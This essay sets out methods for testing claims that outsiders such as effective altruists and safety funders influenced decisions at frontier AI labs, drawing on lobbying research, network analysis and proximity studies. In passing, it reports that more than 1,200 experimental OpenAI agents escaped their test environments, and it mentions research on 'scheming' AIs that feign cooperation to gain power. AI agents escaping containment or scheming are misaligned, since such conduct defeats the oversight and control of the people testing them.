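# How to test claims that outsiders informally influenced frontier AI labs' decisions

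## What an influence claim says and what it would take to prove it

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. For more than a decade, people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe have tried to change how these companies work. Most have no authority over the labs. They write papers, fund research, give talks, make friends and argue. Informal influence occurs when a lab decides something differently as a result. It tends to leave few records, so people disagree about how much there has been.

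Both admirers and opponents of outside efforts to influence frontier AI labs say those efforts have had a great deal of influence. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the large philanthropic funder, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onward. It adds that graduates of a training programme the funder backed early now make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the student newspaper The Stanford Review, accused much the same circle of engineering a campaign to slow AI down. The campaign included an open letter that 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed in July 2026. The same tests apply to both accounts, because both describe outsiders who changed what people inside the labs think and do.

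*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, writers and organisers concerned with severe risks from AI, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. It was once tiny and is now well funded. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Members of the community do not all hold the same views. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan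 that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community."

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. AI risk later became one of the movement's main causes, and many adherents took jobs at the labs. The movement and the AI safety community overlap but are distinct. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

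### Influence, formal power and mere agreement

Political scientists who study lobbying have worked on a very similar problem for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses Jack Nagel's definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, use the word to mean control over outcomes, as distinct from control over resources or other actors. By that definition, a movement with plenty of money and well-placed friends may still have no influence.

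Informal influence means changing a decision without a vote, contract, ownership stake or legal power over it. Company directors, funders who attach conditions to grants and regulators who can impose fines all have formal power. The same person may have formal power at one time and informal influence at another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, once sat on OpenAI's board, and he used formal power whenever he voted there. A single event can also involve both. When OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the directors used formal power. To say that effective altruism led to the firing is to make a further claim about what persuaded them.

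Agreement is easy to mistake for influence. A lab executive who worries about human extinction may have caught the worry from the AI safety community, or from a colleague, or from thinking about the technology. The worry is common enough to make this a real problem. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. (The community may of course have persuaded some of those academics first.)

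The presence of effective altruists at a lab is also weak evidence of influence. Most employees of a large company have no say in most of its decisions, so counting the effective altruists on staff only shows how many people might have had influence. Praise is also different from a claim of influence. At an effective altruism conference in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes praised the movement's work on AI safety as "quite valuable". He then made an influence claim, saying that without the pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", as eNCA reports. This claim is so sweeping that, taken literally, a single person who independently came to take the issue very seriously would refute it.

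### The four links

An influence claim is true only if four things are true together.

**Contact** means that outsiders reached someone who mattered to the decision, whether or not they met. Executives read essays, and they also anticipate reactions. In Dür's example of European farm policy, officials probably foresee how farm lobbies would respond to a reform and draft it accordingly, so the lobbies can shape the result while doing very little. A lab might likewise shelve a plan because its managers expect safety researchers to attack it. In that case, the contact is the managers' knowledge of what those researchers want.

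**Uptake** means that somebody inside the lab repeated the idea, put it in a memo or built on it, and did not just listen politely.

**Decision** means that the idea was among the reasons the decision-makers acted on. A lab can discuss an idea at length, decide on other grounds, and then mention the idea in the announcement because it sounds good.

**Difference** means that without the outsider's influence, the lab would have made the choice at a different time, in a different form or not at all. This includes averting harm. Dür notes that a lobby that seems to have failed may have held off an opponent and prevented an even worse outcome.

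A made-up case shows how a claim can pass three of these and fail the last. A researcher at a non-profit has dinner with a lab's head of security and urges her to let outside experts test the next model before release. The head of security repeats the argument in a memo, which convinces the launch committee to order the test. Contact, uptake and decision all hold, and the researcher could honestly describe this as a success. But the lab had also signed a contract with a large customer that required the same test, by the same testers, in the same week. Without the dinner, the lawyers would have raised the contract and the committee would have ordered the test anyway. The researcher's argument was the committee's actual reason for ordering the test, but it didn't change what happened. If the contract had allowed another two months, the researcher could have truthfully made the smaller claim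 that she affected the timing.

In September 2026, after a week of public alarm about AI safety, it emerged that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that the talks were already under way and that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had prompted them, so the alarm cannot explain why they began. The alarm may have sped them up or changed what the companies were willing to accept, but showing this would require evidence about the pace and content of the talks.

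Wang's charge about the employees' letter rests on two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which openly gave the letter organisational support. Wang connects them to EA through their funders and their leaders' past jobs and donations. If every connection is real, there is a fair case for contact, but that leaves open whether the employees would have organised something similar without help. They had a reason of their own to do so, because a week earlier OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments. The letter also asked the government to act, so even a complete account of its origins would not identify a lab decision that changed. The funder's remark about its trainees similarly places people inside the companies without showing that they affected decisions.

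Because all four links must hold, confidence in the whole claim should be lower than confidence in any one link. If each link is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the whole claim is only about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it is more likely false than true even though every link is plausible.

Much persuasion happens in private, so a researcher may lack sources for one step of an influence claim. Dür warns against treating that gap as proof that no influence occurred. The claim is then unproven, and a critic who calls it false also needs evidence, such as a record showing that the lab had settled the matter before the outsiders got involved.

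### Writing a claim that someone can check

Many influence claims are too vague to test. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence, in its subtitle, for "driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated." A subtitle has no room for particulars, but a reader would need to know whose fear and which decisions to test the claim. A testable claim specifies who influenced whom, through what channel, on which decision, and what changed as a result.

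The table below does this for a claim about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company ties stronger safeguards to specified levels of AI capability. The right-hand column illustrates the form and is not a finding.

| Part | Loose version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The AI safety community | Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy |
| Whom | Anthropic | The executives who approved its policy |
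| Channel | Its ideas were in the air | Meetings and shared drafts before September 2023 |
| Decision | Anthropic took safety seriously | Anthropic published an RSP in September 2023 |
| Change | The community mattered | Without him, the policy would have come at least six months later |

An internal draft with a firm publication date, written before Karnofsky's first meeting with those executives, would seriously weaken the checkable version, but no comparable evidence could weaken the loose version.

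Anyone testing an influence claim needs to choose carefully what to count as the decision and which stage of it to examine. Dür and De Bièvre distinguish the official position that public authorities take from the actual implementation. The same distinction applies to labs, since a company may publish a safety policy and then apply it loosely, and an outsider could have shaped the text without affecting conduct. On the choice of stage, Dür describes a researcher who sees a European law pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they might have shaped the proposal before it became public. In a lab, outsiders might likewise have influenced the earlier decision to put a topic on the agenda.

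Precise claims can miss diffuse influence. Perhaps the community's largest effect was on what ambitious young engineers thought worth worrying about, which no single meeting or memo would capture. That may be true, but to distinguish this effect from a general change in opinion that would have happened anyway, researchers would have to find it in particular decisions by particular people.

### Who counts as an outsider

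People move between the community and the labs, so "who" is the hardest part of many claims to fill in. In 2023 Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy and helped pitch RSPs to the labs. He later wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a post on leaving the funder, that he had spent more than a year helping to design and advocate for a framework. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic. Even in 2023 he was an unusual outsider, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president.

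Whether persuasion counts as outside influence depends on whether it happened before the persuader was hired. If Karnofsky convinced an Anthropic executive of something in 2023, he did so as an outsider. If he did so in 2026, he was an employee advising his employer, possibly with some formal authority, which is how companies ordinarily make decisions. Someone who considers only his present job will miss any outside influence he may have had earlier, while someone who thinks of him chiefly as a philanthropist will credit the movement with work he did as an employee.

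Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy, a funder, to Anthropic raises the same question about a single document. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would start in mid-November 2025 and help design the "character/constitution/spec" of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At Open Philanthropy he had written long reports on power-seeking AI and on "scheming" AIs, which pretend to be cooperative in order to gain power later. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. A passage in it would count as outside influence if Anthropic staff had read and adopted the idea from one of his reports before he arrived, but not if he proposed the passage himself in December, even though the idea and its author would be the same.

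Hiring can also result from agreement. A lab that already accepts an argument will tend to recruit people who make it well, so their later prominence is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Dür lists the selection of decision-makers as a channel of influence, so one can fairly claim that the community changed the labs by supplying their staff. But that is a claim about the hiring decision, and the claimant has to show that the lab would otherwise have hired people with different views.

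People also move from labs to outside groups. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired the lawyer Page Hedley as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that labs form a coalition, which would eventually coordinate with an international body. By Hedley's account, which Alexander quotes from *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise money and win. By 2026 Hedley was a leader of Guidelight, supporting the employees' letter from outside. Coefficient Giving now encourages staff at frontier companies to leave and start their own safety projects, so more people will make this move.

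The distinction between insiders and outsiders nearly disappears with founders. Alexander points to a record of Dario Amodei debating AI risk with safety advocates in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei is now Anthropic's chief executive, and Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization." That label is too strong, because Amodei distances himself from the movement and its members disagree sharply about his company. If it were accurate, it would weaken any claim that EA influenced Anthropic from outside, because EA would already be largely inside the company. It would then be better to test whether Anthropic would exist, or exist in its present form, without the community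 its founders came from.

Close ties also don't show which side influenced the other. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Critics can cite the same friendships and job changes as evidence that the movement captured the labs or that the labs captured the movement.

No rule removes these difficulties, but researchers can limit them by recording each person's role on the date of each link and saying so when someone was an adviser, grantee, spouse or former employee and fits neither category.

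### Three approaches from research on lobbying

The methods for testing such claims come largely from political science, where Dür distinguished three approaches. Researchers using process tracing look for evidence of each step by which a group's efforts could have led to a decision. Those studying attributed influence ask the group, its peers or expert observers how much influence it had. Those studying preference attainment compare the outcome with what the group wanted and treat a close match as a sign of influence. Dür found serious faults in all three and recommended combining them, arguing that influence is hard to measure in much the same way that any other cause is hard to establish.

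## Contact: what network maps and proximity studies can show

The first step in tracing an influence claim is to show contact, usually with a list of connections: who worked where, who funded whom, who married whom. Network researchers turn such lists into maps that they can measure. Some economists have tested whether bringing people physically closer changes what their firms do. Their studies are far stronger evidence than maps, but they concern patents and software. Public arguments about influence on AI labs mostly rest on something like a map.

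### How a network map is built

A network map consists of nodes, which stand for people or organisations, and ties, the lines between them. The mapmaker has to decide what counts as a node and what counts as a tie before collecting any data, and those decisions determine much of the result.

One such decision is who belongs to the AI safety community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research papers, lists organisations that represent work on AI safety. The list includes non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, but also Anthropic and Meta. That is sensible for sorting papers by subject, but in a study of outside influence it would make the two companies outsiders as well as labs. A conversation between two Anthropic employees would then count as contact between the community and a lab.

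Employment, grants and co-authorship leave public records, so they are the easiest ties to map. *Funding chains in the x-risk/AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses data from a website that lists donations and shows an arrow wherever one party had funded another. The first version included individual donors and was too large to read, so the author picked a small set of organisations and people by hand. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the funder was not in that set.

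Marriages, friendships and shared houses are harder to document. They come to light mostly through journalists, lawyers and gossip, and people already under suspicion get the most scrutiny. A company director profiled by three newspapers will seem better connected than a colleague nobody has looked into.

Mapmakers also need to distinguish between kinds of tie and record their dates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both leading donors to AI safety. Investors have an ownership stake, so a map that uses the same line for investments and dinners mixes formal power with informal influence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that the researcher John Schulman joined Anthropic and left within six months for Thinking Machines Lab. An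 undated map would still show him connecting Anthropic to the community years after he left.

The standard measures are simple once the map exists. A node's degree is its number of ties. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of ties needed to get from one to the other. Betweenness centrality identifies brokers by adding up, over every pair of other nodes, the share of the pair's shortest paths that run through a given node. Eigenvector centrality is higher for nodes whose neighbours are central, so a single tie to a hub can count for more than several ties to nodes on the fringe.

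These measures all describe a person's position in the network. Short paths between people are also more common than they seem. If everyone has 100 contacts and the contacts never overlap, each person can reach nearly 10,000 others in two steps. Real contacts overlap a good deal, so the true figure is lower. An idea is unlikely to reach the end of a long path. If each person passes it on to a given contact one time in five, the chance that it survives a chain of four ties is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about one in 600.

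### What published maps of AI safety have found

*What holds AI safety together*, by a team of social science PhD students, is one of the few maps to cover both safety organisations and lab staff. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and two people have a tie if they wrote a paper together. To keep papers with very long author lists from dominating the map, the students gave each tie on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). A tie therefore has a weight of 1 on a two-person paper and 0.1 on a 101-person paper. Between institutions, the weight rises with the number of possible pairings, so a ten-author paper split evenly between two institutions creates a stronger tie (3.3) than one split nine to one (2.3).

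Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. People who listed more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of the authors, but over 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most of them had moved in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but ranked far below elite universities on eigenvector centrality. The students took this as a sign that the labs are insular.

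That ranking depends heavily on the type of tie, and a lab near the edge of a co-authorship network can be at the centre of an investment network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes an illustrative graph of investment in the first half of 2026, which leaves out individuals. The biggest hubs in it are Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

For someone investigating influence, the finding about movers is the most useful because it suggests whom to ask. If an idea reached a lab from a university or non-profit, someone who had worked in both places may well have brought it. The students say they are studying the structure of collaboration, not influence. Their map may also change. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and expert reading lists, and a commenter pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had alone contributed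 to about 185 papers. The students conceded that universities might look central partly because fellows list their graduate school rather than the programme.

A map also needs a comparison with chance. Roytburg and Miller (2025) show how to make one in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased systems. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same field. To test whether chance could explain that figure, they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors 1,000 times and recomputed it each time. They also rewired the ties at random while keeping each author's number of ties fixed. The random maps were almost never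 as divided as the real one.

A diagram of effective altruists' links to a lab would need a similar test, because any large professional group in the San Francisco Bay Area probably has many links to any large technology company there. Neither co-authorship map records friendships, marriages, shared housing or conversations that led to no paper.

### Why a tie is not transmission

Roytburg and Miller use "homophily" to mean the share of ties that fall within a group. A high share doesn't show whether people sought out like-minded partners or came to think alike by working together. The same ambiguity affects almost every inference from a tie.

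Suppose a lab employee shares a house with a researcher from a safety non-profit, and both come to favour outside testing of new models. The researcher may have persuaded the employee, which network scholars call contagion. Or they may have become housemates because they already shared a worry about AI. This is homophily, the tendency of people who already think alike to form ties. Or both may have responded to a shared environment, such as news of the same accident, and would have reached the same view even if they had lived apart.

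*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two imaginary students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. The injuries also change their weights. An observer who knows about the friendship and the weights, but not the injuries, will conclude that one friend affected the other. According to the paper, researchers generally cannot control for every such hidden trait unless they closely control the data collection and can gather very rich information on what draws people together.

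Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that homophily, contagion and the direct effects of people's own traits can generally produce the same patterns in the data. Separating them requires strong assumptions about how the social process works, about having measured the right traits, or both. They also used simple examples to show that asymmetries between friends cannot identify a causal effect. If Ann names Bob as a friend, Bob does not name Ann, and her behaviour follows his more closely than his follows hers, this does not establish that Bob influenced Ann.

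They also found that imitation alone can create a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even where the two have no natural connection. For example, employees from EA backgrounds at a lab might all back a certain policy because they copy one another, and an outsider could easily but wrongly conclude that EA beliefs require it.

The economist Charles Manski described a related trap in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. Say that researchers find lab employees worry more about AI when their friends do. In a simple linear model, an employee's worry depends on the employee's own background (with strength *d*), on the friends' average background (*c*) and on the friends' average worry (*b*). Only *b* is contagion. But the friends' worry depends on their backgrounds too, so once the researchers substitute one equation into the other, the data give them a single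 number for the whole effect of the group:

(*c* + *b* × *d*) / (1 − *b*)

If *d* is 1, this number is 1 both when contagion is strong and there is no other group effect (*b* = 0.5, *c* = 0) and when there is no contagion at all (*b* = 0, *c* = 1). Surveying more employees in the same way will not help researchers tell these cases apart. They need something that changes the friends' worry and affects the employee only through that worry.

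### How much a single tie is worth

A tie can still be evidence of influence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is how many times more probable the tie is if there was influence than if there wasn't. Suppose 60% of comparable people have the same tie, although nobody used them to influence anything. Even if influence always involved that tie, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7. If influence involved it only 80% of the time, the ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.3.

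A ratio of 1.7 should change anyone's estimate only a little. A sceptic who gave the influence claim a 20% chance beforehand would raise it to about 29%. If only 5% of comparable people had the tie, the ratio could be as high as 20, and the same sceptic could raise the estimate to as much as 83%. The rarity of a tie therefore matters more than its closeness. The 60% used for the share of comparable people with the tie is invented, but an investigator can look for the real figure by listing people in similar posts who had no part in the decision and counting how many have the tie.

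Adding more ties does not solve this problem. Their ratios can be multiplied only if the ties are independent, and someone who speaks at EA conferences is quite likely to have an EA Forum account and a past employer with EA funding. Five independent ties with a ratio of 1.7 each would have a combined ratio of more than 12, but if the other four follow almost automatically from the first, the combined ratio is little more than 1.7.

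Missing ties can be more informative than recorded ones if the records are good. A claim that two people settled a policy over dinner fails if their complete diaries show that they never met. Anyone still claiming influence would have to argue that it came through an essay, an intermediary or an anticipated reaction.

### The links behind *Pacing the Frontier*

Wang's investigation of the July 2026 employees' letter is in effect a network map in prose. It draws on public professional profiles, forum accounts, campaign-finance records and lists of funders. The link closest to the letter is well established, because two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode AI, openly supported the letter. The other links run from those non-profits back to effective altruism.

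Page Hedley of Guidelight has fairly strong links to effective altruism (EA), enough to show that he has moved in EA circles for a decade. His EA Forum account dates from 2015, and he spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and he advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

The other links are much weaker evidence. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, before Hedley became a director, so the money cannot have given Bankman-Fried leverage over his work there. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political action committee that gets most of its funding from a group whose main funder is Anthropic, but donors to the same committee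 may never have spoken to each other. Wang also cites Adler's earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder he calls a "fellow effective altruist". Even if the label is right, a former employer's philosophy is weak evidence of who organised a letter years later.

Wang's chain of links does not establish who first suggested the letter, who drafted it, how the organisers gathered signatures or whether any funder knew about it in advance. Evidence on any of these would be more useful than another biographical connection. A draft from before the disclosure of the agents' escape on 21 July would support Wang's charge that the effort was premeditated, although lab employees might equally have written that draft.

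Shared environment is a serious rival explanation here. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the incident in his press release. The letter followed on 28 July. Wang points out that both members had accepted donations from Anthropic. Even without those donations, legislators and engineers would probably react to the same alarming news in the same week.

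The map also does not extend to the people who signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Some gave their reasons. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he had found the recent pace "a shock". Schulman wanted to establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Unlike the organisers' biographies, these comments concern the signatories' own reasons, but they do not rule out outside influence, because people often forget where they picked up an opinion.

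Guidelight and Encode may have influenced the letter without persuading anyone, perhaps by supplying a website and a mailing list to people who already agreed. That would have affected the letter's timing and size, but it would be a much smaller contribution than Wang's account suggests.

### From Helen Toner to Anthropic in five questions

A lawyer drew a similar chain in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. On 1 October 2025, the parties' lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist when its board fired Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asking questions that linked Helen Toner, a director at the time of the firing, to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

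| What Eddy put to Sutskever | His answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Toner was once associated with Open Philanthropy | He had "vague knowledge" of it | A past affiliation, without dates or names |
| Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky | He believed so, at least at some point | A colleague or acquaintance in common |
| Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei | Yes | A close tie to Anthropic's president |
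| Daniela and Dario Amodei are siblings and both at Anthropic | Yes | A family tie within the company |
| Karnofsky is also associated with Anthropic | He believed so, at least at some point | A job that began in January 2025, 14 months after the firing |

The ties seem real, and they connect Toner to Anthropic in four steps, through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. But they do not show that any information or influence passed between them. In this exchange, Eddy did not ask whether Toner had discussed Altman with Karnofsky or with either Amodei. Sutskever might not have known, as he had said a few minutes earlier that he and Toner did not interact often in 2023.

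The base rate of such ties is probably high as well, because Open Philanthropy funded so much work on AI risk that many people with the background for Toner's seat would have had some connection to it, and through it to Karnofsky and his wife. The chain also leads to only one of the three independent directors with whom Sutskever had discussed Altman's conduct. An even-handed investigator would draw the same map for the other two, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and look for their ties to OpenAI's other competitors.

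Eddy then turned to better evidence, an article Toner published in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought publishing it was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate". The article is direct evidence of what Toner was willing to say in public a month before the firing, and interpreting it doesn't require tracing connections through spouses and siblings. But it may show only that she agreed with Anthropic, since an expert can come to admire a company's safety practices by reading about them.

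### Studies that isolate contact

To find out whether contact itself changes anything, researchers need people to meet for reasons unrelated to what they already think. Economists who study innovation have found several ways to arrange such meetings or to use ones that happened by accident.

#### Assigned offices

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 startups at one of the largest technology co-working hubs in the United States. The hub occupied a five-storey building, and the data run from August 2014 to January 2017, according to *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The startups did not choose their neighbours, so two on the same corridor should have been no more alike, on average, than two on different floors. This addresses homophily, the tendency of similar startups to group together.

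The researchers then looked at whether a startup adopted a web technology that another startup in the building already used. Close neighbours were more likely to do so, but startups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor looked no different from startups on separate floors. NBER reports that at 21 to 30 metres, only startups with access to a common area became more likely to adopt, by over four percentage points. Knowledge spread most between startups that socialised with each other but were in different lines of business.

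The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how the hub assigned rooms. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, an earlier working paper, called the assignment random, but the version the journal accepted called it exogenous. That is a weaker claim, meaning that the assignment did not depend on anything that would also affect adoption. Filling rooms as they fall vacant could meet that standard, but readers then have to trust that startups arriving in the same month were not alike in some relevant way. Even neighbours placed together by chance share an environment, since one salesman may visit the whole corridor. Still, the findings about common areas and socialising make conversation the more likely channel.

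#### Closed saloons

In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) used American states' prohibition of alcohol as a natural experiment. Prohibition closed the saloons where people drank and talked in "wet" counties, which had allowed alcohol until then. Counties that were already dry had no saloons to lose, so they serve as a comparison group. Andrews compared the change in patenting between the two groups. If patents had fallen by 10% in the wet counties and risen by 2% in the dry ones, for instance, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of about 12%.

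Andrews found that previously wet counties had 8 to 18% fewer patents per year relative to consistently dry ones. The effect was largest in the first three years, and patenting then rebounded. However, his later summary for the Cato Institute, *Bar Talk*, reported that people in wet counties who had held patents before prohibition were still patenting less five years on, relative to their counterparts in dry counties. This suggests that they struggled to replace their old circle of contacts.

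The design assumes that wet and dry counties would otherwise have followed the same trend. Closing the saloons might also have hurt local business, and inventors might have suffered from that rather than from the loss of conversation. Andrews checked this by looking at people who seldom used saloons. According to Atlas Obscura's *How Prohibition Tossed a Wet Blanket on America's Inventors*, the decline was much smaller among women, who were generally unwelcome in bars, and prohibition also had less effect on serial inventors, many of whom worked for companies and could talk to colleagues. A general slump should have hurt both groups too.

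#### Phones and patents

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, came closest to observing meetings directly. They used smartphone location data from September 2016 to November 2017 and matched about 51,500 workers to 18,360 workplaces of patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They assumed that a phone's owner worked in a building if the phone appeared there during at least 20 different hours in a month. Two workers counted as meeting if both spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square of land, about 150 metres on each side. The researchers divided these meetings by the number that could have occurred given which phones were reporting, so that firms with better reception would not appear to meet more often. Their outcome was how often one firm's patent applications cited another's.

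A raw correlation between meetings and citations would prove little. Engineers at Apple who admire a Google patent may cite it and also arrange to meet its inventor. The researchers therefore used an instrument, meaning something that changes how often people meet but has no other connection to what they cite. For Apple and Google it works as follows:

1. Draw a circle with a radius of one kilometre around each headquarters and find the other firms inside.
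2. Pair each firm near Apple with each firm near Google, and keep only pairs whose industries never cite each other's patents and hardly trade with each other.
3. Count how often the workers in those pairs cross paths, leaving out any encounter within five kilometres of Apple or Google.
4. Use that count to predict how often Apple and Google workers meet, and relate patent citations only to the predicted part.

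Cooks at a catering firm near Apple and scientists at a medical equipment company near Google have no business reason to see each other. If they often end up in the same places, the area's roads, housing and restaurants must be bringing them together, and these will bring Apple and Google staff together too. The prediction in the fourth step therefore excludes meetings that Apple's engineers arranged because they liked a patent. It still assumes that the neighbours' encounters are unrelated to citations in any other way, so the researchers also controlled for distance, driving time and differences between the firms' workers in income, education and race.

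The researchers estimate that eliminating a quarter of face-to-face meetings would reduce citations by about 8%. Meetings had twice as large an effect as physical distance. The instrumented estimate of the effect of meetings was also about twice as large as the raw correlation, which the researchers attribute to errors in the phone data. Poor records of contact can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

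Atkin and colleagues also tried to distinguish chance meetings from planned ones. They built one version of the instrument from working hours and another from nights and weekends, reasoning that the first would reflect planned meetings more. The two versions gave similar results, which the researchers took as evidence that they were measuring chance encounters. They suspect that these are mostly between acquaintances who bump into each other, not strangers who strike up a conversation.

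All of this evidence shows that people were near each other, and we can only infer that they talked. In UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation*, Chen says he could see two people enter the same coffee house at the same time but cannot prove that they spoke. The study also cannot fully rule out that firms cited the people they met in place of others, in which case the meetings redirected citations without adding any.

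### What a comparable study of labs would need

A study of AI labs would first need contact that the participants did not choose. Offices that house both lab employees and outside safety researchers could assign desks by lottery. An oversubscribed fellowship could award places by lottery, and a conference organiser could randomise dinner seating. Phone location data would be harder to use now than in 2017, when most users still let apps track them in the background.

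Beforehand, the researchers would also have to record the employees' opinions and choose an outcome to measure, such as whether an employee formally proposes outside testing of a model within a year. If 10% would make such a proposal anyway and contact raises that to 14%, the study would need roughly 1,000 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because colleagues talk to each other. No such calculation is possible for the labs' major policies, because there are only a few labs and each adopts its first responsible scaling policy once.

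Results about patents and software may not carry over to safety policies. American firms have a legal duty to report relevant earlier inventions they know about, so learning of a patent can be enough to produce a citation. A startup can try a web technology without asking anyone and drop it the next month. A lab has no obligation to adopt a safety policy just because one of its staff has heard about it. Executives have to agree to the policy, it may delay a product, and a competitor may gain from the delay. Informing someone is easier than persuading a company to act against its commercial interest, which suggests that casual contact would affect policy less.

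The effect could also be larger in rare cases. A lab's policy may depend on three or four people, and one long friendship with a chief executive might outweigh any number of chance meetings between engineers. The proximity studies can't show whether this happens, because they average over thousands of ordinary workers. Even an excellent experiment showing that dinners with safety researchers change lab employees' minds would only raise the starting probability that Karnofsky's meetings affected Anthropic's policy in 2023. The rest of the evidence would have to come from what the people involved said, wrote and decided.

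## Timelines: when an idea appeared and when a lab adopted it

A quick first test of an influence claim is to put the records in date order, because outsiders cannot have given a lab an idea that it was using before they thought of it. But ideas usually reach a lab before they are published, through drafts, calls and meetings, so the order of publication can be the reverse of the order in which people had the idea, as happened with responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

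### How to date an idea

1. Write the idea down in one sentence, narrow enough that a document either contains it or doesn't, such as "a developer should stop scaling up its models when tests reveal abilities that its safeguards cannot handle".
2. Find the outsiders' earliest dated statement of it, including talks, forum posts and drafts.
3. Date the lab's first private use (a memo, a draft, a calendar entry) separately from its first public use.
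4. List everyone else who put the idea forward in the interval, including governments and the lab's own staff.
5. Look for marks of copying, such as distinctive terms, the same parts in the same order, acknowledgements, footnotes and archived drafts.

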